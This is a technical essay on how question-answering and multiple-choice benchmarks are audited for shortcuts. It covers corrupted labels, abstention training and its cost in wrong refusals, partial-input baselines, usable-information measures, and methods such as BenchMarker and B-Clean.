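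Another possibility is that BERT learned from the correct labels that remained. SQuAD 2.0 has nearly 90,000 answerable training items, so almost 9,000 of them still had the right answer. The wrong labels were random, so they gave BERT no consistent rule to learn. If a passage contains 100 phrases of the right length, each wrong phrase is the label about 0.9% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, so the right answer is still the best single prediction. Training on the 9,000 correct items alone would show how much the wrong labels reduced BERT's accuracy.

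TriviaQA's score of 0.0 is also odd, because even random guesses should sometimes overlap with the right answer. The model probably abstained instead of guessing. Sen and Saffari did not alter the "impossible" items, whose label is always "no answer". Suppose a third of the training items are impossible, as in SQuAD 2.0, and a model can't tell which ones. The label is then "no answer" 33% of the time and the right phrase at most 0.67 × 10% = 6.7% of the time. The model will abstain, and abstaining on an answerable question scores zero. The lowest scores in the table may partly reflect how often BERT abstained, and a test that forced it to answer could give quite different results.

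Wrong labels do more damage when they follow a pattern. In *Corrupted but Not Broken*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language model based on Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 items with images. For 60% of the items, they had GPT-4o replace the correct answer with a wrong one, such as two giraffes instead of three. The model's average score on 11 intact tests was 39.1, compared with 61.7 after clean training. A model trained on only 40,000 clean items scored 59.3. The corrupted set also contained 40,000 correct items, so the 60,000 wrong answers lowered the score by about 20 points.

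Most of this loss was reversible. Gou and colleagues looked for weights that strongly affected the model's output on corrupted items but not on clean ones. Disabling these weights, 1.4% of the total, raised the score to 57.1 without further training. Fine-tuning on clean items also helped, and 20,000 were enough to improve every corrupted model they tried.

They conclude that the model had learned to give wrong answers while keeping its ability to give right ones. Two other results support this. When they left one type of task uncorrupted, the model did about as well on that type as after clean training. Models trained on corrupted data were also better than the clean model at recognising wrong answers. But the repair needs examples of both clean and corrupted items, and it would probably work less well on a model that had to learn the task from corrupted data.

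### Truthful labels for un-answerable items

Researchers can also keep the damaged text and change the label to "no answer" or "invalid". Training on the new label affects the model very differently from training on the original one.

If four-option items are missing their passage and question, and the options contain no cues, each option is equally likely to be correct under the original labels. The training loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the labelled answer, and its average is lowest when the model gives each option 25%. Giving any probability to "no answer" would raise the loss, because that is never the label, so the model learns to guess. If the items are labelled "no answer" instead, the loss approaches zero as the model's probability for "no answer" approaches 100%.

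Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this as learning a "blind guess", the one response distribution that minimises the loss over all the items a model can't answer:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the label or reward for item $i$. One test of the idea used Llama-2-7B and questions that were complete but required knowledge the model lacked. After training with the original TriviaQA answers, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. After training with the unfamiliar items relabelled "I don't know", it gave that response more often instead. Putting the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen items didn't work, because the model then used the phrase equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

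Rewards have the same effect. In one experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options averaged 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, since guessing was then the better choice, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a more general scoring rule. A correct answer scores $1-\tau$, a wrong one scores $-\tau$, and abstaining scores 0. An answer that is right with probability $p$ has an expected score of $p-\tau$, so the model should answer only if $p$ is greater than $\tau$. Ordinary accuracy is the case where $\tau$ is zero, and then any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

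Relabelling worked in the 2019 experiment only because the training set also contained intact items. A model trained only on the label "no answer" would give it to every question on the clean test. In *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) therefore mixed intact items with an equal number of scrambled ones. They cut texts into single words, pairs or triples, shuffled the pieces, and labelled the results "invalid". On reading, inference and grammar tasks, the models marked at least 92% of scrambled test items as invalid and wrongly rejected between 0.07% and 3.15% of intact items.

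A model could detect scrambling from odd neighbouring words without using word order to work out what a sentence means. Al-Negheimish and colleagues checked this with HANS, a set of inference items in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. In one group of items, the second sentence is a continuous piece of the first but doesn't follow from it. BERT's accuracy on this group rose from 0.6% to 38.1%. It had evidently stopped always treating shared words as proof of entailment, but its accuracy was still below the 50% expected from guessing.

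The method failed on part of SWAG, a test in which models choose the most likely continuation of a scene. Scrambling the opening sentence still made little difference to BERT's answers. A model trained without that sentence gets 60% of SWAG right, so training on the intact items did little to make BERT use it, and adding scrambled copies didn't help.

### The cost in wrong refusals

Teaching a model to abstain also makes it withhold some correct answers. In one experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), relabelling unknown training items as "I don't know" raised accuracy on answered questions from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of the questions. If the original model answered all of them, correct answers fell from 43 to 36 per hundred questions, and wrong answers fell from 57 to 22. Whether that is an improvement depends on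 how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Many refusals can also be wrong. *TIAR* (2026) tested R-Tuning, an earlier method of teaching models to express uncertainty, with Llama-3.1-8B on six kinds of unanswerable question. The share of refusals that were correct ranged from 73%, for questions with false premises, to 99%. The model also identified fewer than half of the questions with false premises.

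*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems made models less likely to answer "I don't know" when a problem was unanswerable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that answer to 30% of one set of unanswerable problems before the training and 8% after it. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems altered, for example by deleting a key fact or the question itself, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The rate on the same test rose to 85%. Accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems. With half the problems altered, the average accuracy of another version of the model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell by about ten points.

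Some of this loss may come from bad labels. A language model altered the problems, and about 13% of the alterations the researchers checked were faulty. Any faulty alteration that left a problem solvable would have taught the trained model to refuse problems it could solve. Refusals also rose from 9% to 99% on unanswerable factual questions, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable tests were in mathematics, so the model might have been refusing nearly every factual question, answerable or not.

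A penalty for wrong refusals is the obvious remedy. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, calculate how large it needs to be. Suppose a model thinks a problem is unsolvable with probability $p$, and would solve it with probability $\epsilon$ if it is solvable. A correct solution or a correct refusal earns 1, a wrong solution earns 0, and a wrong refusal earns $\rho$. Trying to solve the problem is the better choice when

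$$(1-p)\,\epsilon > p + (1-p)\,\rho, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{\epsilon-\rho}{1+\epsilon-\rho}$$

For a weak model with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and no penalty, the limit is 0.09, so the model should refuse unless it is at least 91% sure the problem is solvable. With a penalty of −0.5, the limit rises to 0.375.

Training Qwen3-4B for 320 steps on mathematics problems and puzzles, some with contradictions built in, raised its detection of unsolvable problems from 38.8% to 87.5% and its accuracy on solvable ones from 43.4% to 69.4%. Shorter 120-step runs show what each part of the training contributed.

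| Training problems | Penalty for wrong refusals | Solvable problems solved (%) | Unsolvable problems detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable only | No | 57.7 | 62.6 |
| Solvable only | Yes | 65.2 | 44.4 |
| Both kinds | No | 60.6 | 84.8 |
| Both kinds | Yes | 62.6 | 81.5 |

Unsolvable problems clearly improved detection. They raised accuracy on solvable problems by 2.9 points without the penalty but lowered it by 2.6 points with the penalty, so most of the gain in solving must have come from ordinary practice. The model didn't start refusing everything when there was no penalty, probably because it could already solve far more than 10% of the problems. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, using the penalty without unsolvable examples cut detection from 68.8% to 4.2%, because the model had no examples in which refusing was right.

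Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, discourage indiscriminate refusal in another way. "I don't know" costs 1 point on an answerable question. On an unanswerable one it earns only 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly identifies what is missing. About 30% of their training questions are unanswerable, so a model that refused everything without a correct explanation would average 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.61 points, compared with 0 for a model that answered every question wrongly. (Both figures leave out a separate reward of 1 point for correct formatting.)

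It may be easier to leave the answering model unchanged and decide separately whether to trust each answer. For ReClor, a multiple-choice reading test, *Answer Uncertainty and Unanswerability for Multiple-Choice Machine Reading Comprehension* reports that using a model's own uncertainty worked better than building a system with a "none of the above" option. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to answer with reinforcement learning, which gave no consistent improvement, although they used only 504 training questions. They also trained a separate copy of the model to judge whether an answer was correct. On TriviaQA, this judge accepted answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of the accepted answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence accepted answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On Natural Questions, which the judge had not been trained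 on, it still beat the filter but scored worse than a system that always abstains.

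## What an above-chance score shows about a dataset and a model

Si and colleagues drew three conclusions that each need different evidence: the datasets have artefacts, BERT relies on keywords, and BERT has not learned to understand.

| Claim | Most useful experiment | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset has artefacts | Partial-input baseline (corrupted training, corrupted test) | A way to tell artefacts from knowledge and memorised items |
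| A normally trained model relies on them | Clean training, then test items on which the cue points to a wrong answer | Edits that change the cue and nothing else |
| The model does not understand | None of the four pairings alone | Errors a competent reader would not make, and evidence that the ability is missing rather than unused |

If a partial-input baseline beats chance, some items don't require the missing text. The model could be using artefacts in the dataset or ordinary knowledge to answer them. An above-chance score is weaker evidence of artefacts when the model is trained on corrupted data and tested on clean data, because the model can also use the test passages.

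If a model's score doesn't drop under test-time ablation, the model can do without the passage. It may still rely on the passage when it has one, just as a student who could guess an answer from the options may read the text anyway.

Testing the claim about understanding requires items where a shortcut gives the wrong answer but a competent reader would be right. Errors on these items are evidence that the model followed the shortcut, but the model may still have been able to read the text. For example, the model that Gou and colleagues repaired had kept an ability it wasn't using. The 2019 pairing is especially poor evidence, since fluent readers would pass its clean test too.

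### Usable information

Accuracy records only whether a model's first choice was right. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure how much an input reduces a model's uncertainty about the label. Encrypting a passage leaves its information intact in the classical sense, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but BERT could no longer use it. Usable information is therefore relative to a family of models $\mathcal{V}$, such as all the models that fine-tuning BERT could produce:

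$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average of $-\log_2 p$ that any model in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can reach without the input, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the same quantity when the model has the input $X$. Researchers estimate both by fine-tuning one copy of a model on empty strings and another on the real inputs, then averaging each copy's $-\log_2 p$ over held-out items.

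SNLI has three equally common labels, so a sentence pair can provide at most 1.58 bits of information about its label. Averaged over the three classes, the pairs contain about 1.19 bits that BERT can use. Shuffled pairs still contain 1.11 bits, the hypothesis alone contains 0.57, and the premise alone contains none.

That doesn't make the premise useless. Together with the hypothesis it raises the total from 0.57 to 1.19 bits, so it adds 0.62 bits to what the hypothesis already provides. Ethayarajh and colleagues calculate such additions with a conditional version of the measure. For a reading test with passage $P$, question $Q$ and options $O$, it is

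$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(P \to Y \mid Q, O) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Q, O) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Q, O, P)$$

In an invented four-option test, the question and options let a model rule out two options on half the items, and the passage then determines the answer. On the other half, the question and options don't help, and the passage rules out two options. The model divides its probability equally among the options that remain.

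| Input | Uncertainty, first half | Uncertainty, second half | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 25% |
| Question and options | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 37.5% |
| Question, options and passage | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 75% |

The question and options provide 0.5 bits, and the passage adds 1 bit. A model without passages therefore has a third of the usable information, but it keeps only a quarter of the accuracy gain over chance. These fractions differ because narrowing four options to two and narrowing two to one each take one bit, but the first raises accuracy by 25 percentage points and the second by 50.

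The measure also helps explain why the 2019 scores are hard to interpret. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume the training and test items come from the same distribution. A BERT model trained without passages but tested with them breaks this assumption, so its performance estimates neither $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Q, O)$ nor $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Q, O, P)$.

One weakness of usable information is that it doesn't distinguish an artefact from knowledge, because both lower uncertainty. Another is that it depends on a model's confidence. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten rounds, the estimates of usable information were lowest at the end. Accuracy had dropped only slightly by then, because the models became less certain of the correct labels long before they started choosing wrong ones.

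### A baseline at chance does not clear a dataset

If a partial-input baseline fails, the dataset may still have artefacts that are visible only in the full input. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding code words to SNLI. Each premise got the word A, C or E, and each hypothesis got B, D or F. A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction and A with D neutral, while C and E matched the same three words to the labels differently. No single code word predicts the label, so the code words don't help a model that sees only one sentence, but a model that sees both can score 100% from the code words alone.

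They also looked for such artefacts in the real SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the first model had missed. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", the added word is "camera", and the correct label is contradiction, apparently because children in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras.

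This may not be an artefact, since a person might also guess that a child facing a camera is smiling. But one noun is clearly not enough to show that the two sentences contradict each other. Neither a hypothesis-only nor a premise-only baseline would find the pattern.

An options-only baseline could score at chance on a reading test that a program can mostly solve by counting words. Richardson's word-matching program, for example, could do well on MC160 even if the options alone gave no clue to the answer.

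A baseline can also fail because the model is too weak or has too little training data, as DeBERTa did on the ten-option benchmarks where Qwen3-4B detected cues.

### Whether models rely on cues when they have the question

*Artifacts or Abduction* showed that language models can often choose the right answer from the options alone. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether this ability explains models' rankings when the models also see the question. They built pairs of questions with the same two options but different answers. For example, both questions might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with the sun correct for one and the rain for the other. A model that ignores the question can't do better than 50% on these pairs.

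To avoid writing new questions, they searched 7,611 existing ones from six commonsense datasets. They linked two questions if the right answer to each had nearly the same meaning as one of the other's wrong options. They kept the largest set of links in which no question appeared twice, which left 820 questions.

Twelve language models ranked almost the same on these questions as on the original datasets. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. If there were no ties, four of the 66 pairs of models changed order with five examples and three with ten. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models owed its rank mainly to options-only shortcuts.

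If the models' ranking stays the same on the new questions, that is good evidence that no model relied on shortcuts much more than the others did. It is weaker evidence that the models didn't rely on them at all, because the ranking would also stay the same if every model lost ten points. A stricter score would give credit only when a model answers both questions of a pair correctly, so a model that always picks the same option would score zero.

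*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a similar test for natural language inference, which checks whether a model given both sentences ignores the premise. But a replacement premise or question may differ from the original in unintended ways. *Auditing Failure Attribution*, which studies models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, keeps the record of the agent's work, leaves the error in place, and moves only a cue, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

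It also points out that comparing a model with a cue-based predictor requires counting losses as well as gains:

$$\text{model's accuracy} - \text{predictor's accuracy} = \text{gains} - \text{losses}$$

Suppose an options-only classifier answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and a model with the full input answers 70 correctly. The model may have solved all 40 questions that the classifier solved plus 30 others, or only 25 of those 40 plus 45 others. In the second case, the model missed 15 questions that the cue in the options was enough to solve, so it can't have followed that cue every time it led to the right answer.

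### Audits and the effect of luck

Audits are meant to find faulty items before anyone relies on the scores. *BenchMarker*, by Balepur and colleagues, flags an item as having a shortcut if language models answer it correctly from the options alone but guess incorrectly what the question was. GPT-5, which judged whether a guessed question matched the real one, agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 items.

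Removing the flagged items from 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten language models. Averaged across the benchmarks, the models scored 73% on the flagged items and 77% on the rest. If the flagged items gave away their answers, the models would more likely have scored higher on them.

Lucky guesses may explain some of the items that *BenchMarker* flags as shortcuts. *BenchMarker* takes a majority vote of three models. If all three guess independently among four options, at least two are right about 16% of the time. Their guess at the question will usually be wrong, so the item counts as a shortcut. *BenchMarker* flags 12% of MMLU, which has four options, so luck could account for much of that. It also flags 12% of MMLU-Pro, but with ten options the same calculation gives only 3%. Shortcuts that don't come from luck are therefore probably more common in MMLU-Pro, which is consistent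 with the trained classifier's higher above-chance score on that benchmark.

Luck matters even more when researchers delete every item that any model gets right, as Asadi and colleagues do in B-Clean, a procedure for comparing models on image benchmarks. Each model first answers the questions without the images. The researchers remove every question that at least one model answered correctly, then test all the models on the rest with the images.

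They tried it with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On a question whose text gives no clue, three independent guessers would produce at least one correct answer with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^3$$

where $m$ is the number of options. This is 49% for five options and 58% for four, so B-Clean can be expected to discard about half of the perfectly sound questions. The table compares its actual removals with this figure. The last column shows how many questions it would remove if each model kept its real score without images but its correct answers fell on questions independently of the other models'.

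| Benchmark | Options | Questions | Removed | Expected from pure guessing | Expected from independent successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 1,730 | 75.3% | 57.8% | 85.5% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 2,000 | 74.3% | 48.8% | 82.3% |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 1,042 | 77.0% | 48.8% | 79.0% |

The number of questions removed is well above what pure guessing would produce, so the text does help the models. It more likely helps them rule out some options on many questions and guess among the rest than gives away the answers to some questions and no clue to the others. In the second case, the models should succeed on the same questions, but on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, their successes overlapped hardly more than independent ones would. A single correct guess is therefore a poor basis for sorting questions into compromised and clean.

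The next table gives the models' accuracy with images, before and after the removals.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro after the removals. Asadi and colleagues see this as a sign that guessing without images had partly inflated the original rankings. On MedXpertQA-MM, however, the models were only 0.4 points apart before the removals and 2.0 points apart after them, and with 514 questions left, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The change on MMMU-Pro is more convincing because GPT-5.1 lost an eight-point lead, although the new order depends on a difference of about five questions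 out of 428.

GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from guessing, possibly because of how the questions were selected. A model that can't interpret an image may fall back on the option it finds most plausible from the text, so it will often choose the same option with and without the image. B-Clean removes the questions where that choice is correct and keeps those where it is wrong, so the model could score close to zero on the images it can't interpret. Chance is therefore no longer the right minimum to expect on such a test. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute measures or comparing them with those of models that took no part in the cleaning.

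In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activations of two vision-language models to recognise responses that would have been much the same without the image. On matched pairs of responses, a linear classifier was right 72% of the time for one model and 61% for the other, where chance was 50%. Accuracy dropped substantially when they used B-Clean's criterion to label the image-dependent responses. Whether B-Clean keeps a question may therefore be weak evidence of how a model answers it with the image. Their own labels are uncertain too, since a model can use an image and still give the answer it would have given without it.

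A stricter rule for removal would keep many sound questions. If a question were removed only when at least two of the three models answered it correctly, pure guessing would remove 10% of five-option questions instead of 49%, but more questions with real cues would remain. Repeating each question with the options in a different order would also help, provided the model doesn't keep guessing the same option.

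### Training a guesser on the test set

Brown and colleagues avoid some of these problems by basing each question's score on probability. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that their text-only model gives to the correct option after training on other parts of the test. A lucky guess to which the model gave 30% therefore scores much lower than a confident answer to which it gave 95%.

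Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about 25% on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar, whose questions were selected to need the image, and by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench. Testing the model only before training would have made the two benchmarks look equally sound.

Brown and colleagues then made a smaller version of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters for each question type, which removed 54% of the questions. They measured the effect on a video model that had trained on similar questions:

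| Test | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| After filtering | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 on average, so the choice of questions mattered. B-Clean's results can't show this without a similar comparison. An automatic method that repeatedly removed the questions with the highest scores from a simpler guesser widened the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7. On MMMU, where Brown and colleagues had found few learnable patterns, removing 100 questions had no more effect than random removal.

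The filtered test still has shortcuts, since the video model scores 32.0 without the videos. The filters also changed what the test covers, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Filtering by common answers can create a new pattern. If it removes most of the questions whose answer is "2", a model can learn to avoid that answer. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the audit on the filtered set, so the size of this problem is unknown.

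### Repairing questions instead of deleting them

Rewriting a question that models can guess keeps its subject matter in the dataset. For *PoVisLE*, a Polish image benchmark, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026, *Jako Tako or Fluent?*) gave 11 models the image and options but not the question. They reviewed any item that more than about 60% of the models answered correctly, then wrote better distractors, added options or removed the options, depending on the item. If the models guessed independently among four options, at least seven of the 11 would be right less than 1% of the time, so this rule seldom flags an item by luck. The team also reworded or removed questions that models could answer without the image.

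Repairing a dataset often introduces new faults. *BenchMarker* finds that MMLU-Pro's additional distractors lowered average accuracy from 79% to 63%, but also that the share of items with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks about the change in an element's atomic number. The correct answer is "zero", but a language model had added "does not change" as a distractor. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from models choosing correct answers that are marked wrong. GoldenSwag removed many of HellaSwag's items with several correct answers, but the share of items with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%.

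*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new questions for 540 images. Without the images, six open models answered only 1–9% of the new questions correctly. But they also scored only 5–9% on the original questions without the images, compared with 40–69% when the images were included, so the rewriting can't be the main reason for the low scores. The hardest new questions, which Gemini wrote from the image alone, also had the least reliable answers. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of those answers, compared with 12–22% for the other three kinds of rewritten question.

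### Free-form answers

Removing the options eliminates every cue in them. Chandak and colleagues propose giving a model only the question and having a second model check whether its response matches a reference answer. Matching is easier than judging the response without a reference. They tested the method on competition mathematics, where a program can check answers exactly, and used Scott's π to measure how well each grading method agreed with the program. Scott's π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Matching with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, compared with 0.72 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3 judging without the reference and 0.26 for multiple-choice scoring.

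The change of format affected both scores and rankings. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20%, and the best models scored 60%. Part of such a drop comes from losing lucky guesses. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest would score 70% on average on the multiple-choice version.

Free-form testing also discards sound items, because many questions depend on their options to show what kind of answer is wanted, or have several correct answers. For example, "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" works well with four options but has many correct answers without them. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they kept only those with one clear answer, and the remaining set contained a larger share of science and mathematics. They did not test whether models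 could fool the matcher with vague or multiple answers.

A free-form reading test also needs its own partial-input baseline, because a model may be able to answer some of the questions without the passage, as GPT-4o did on HotpotQA.
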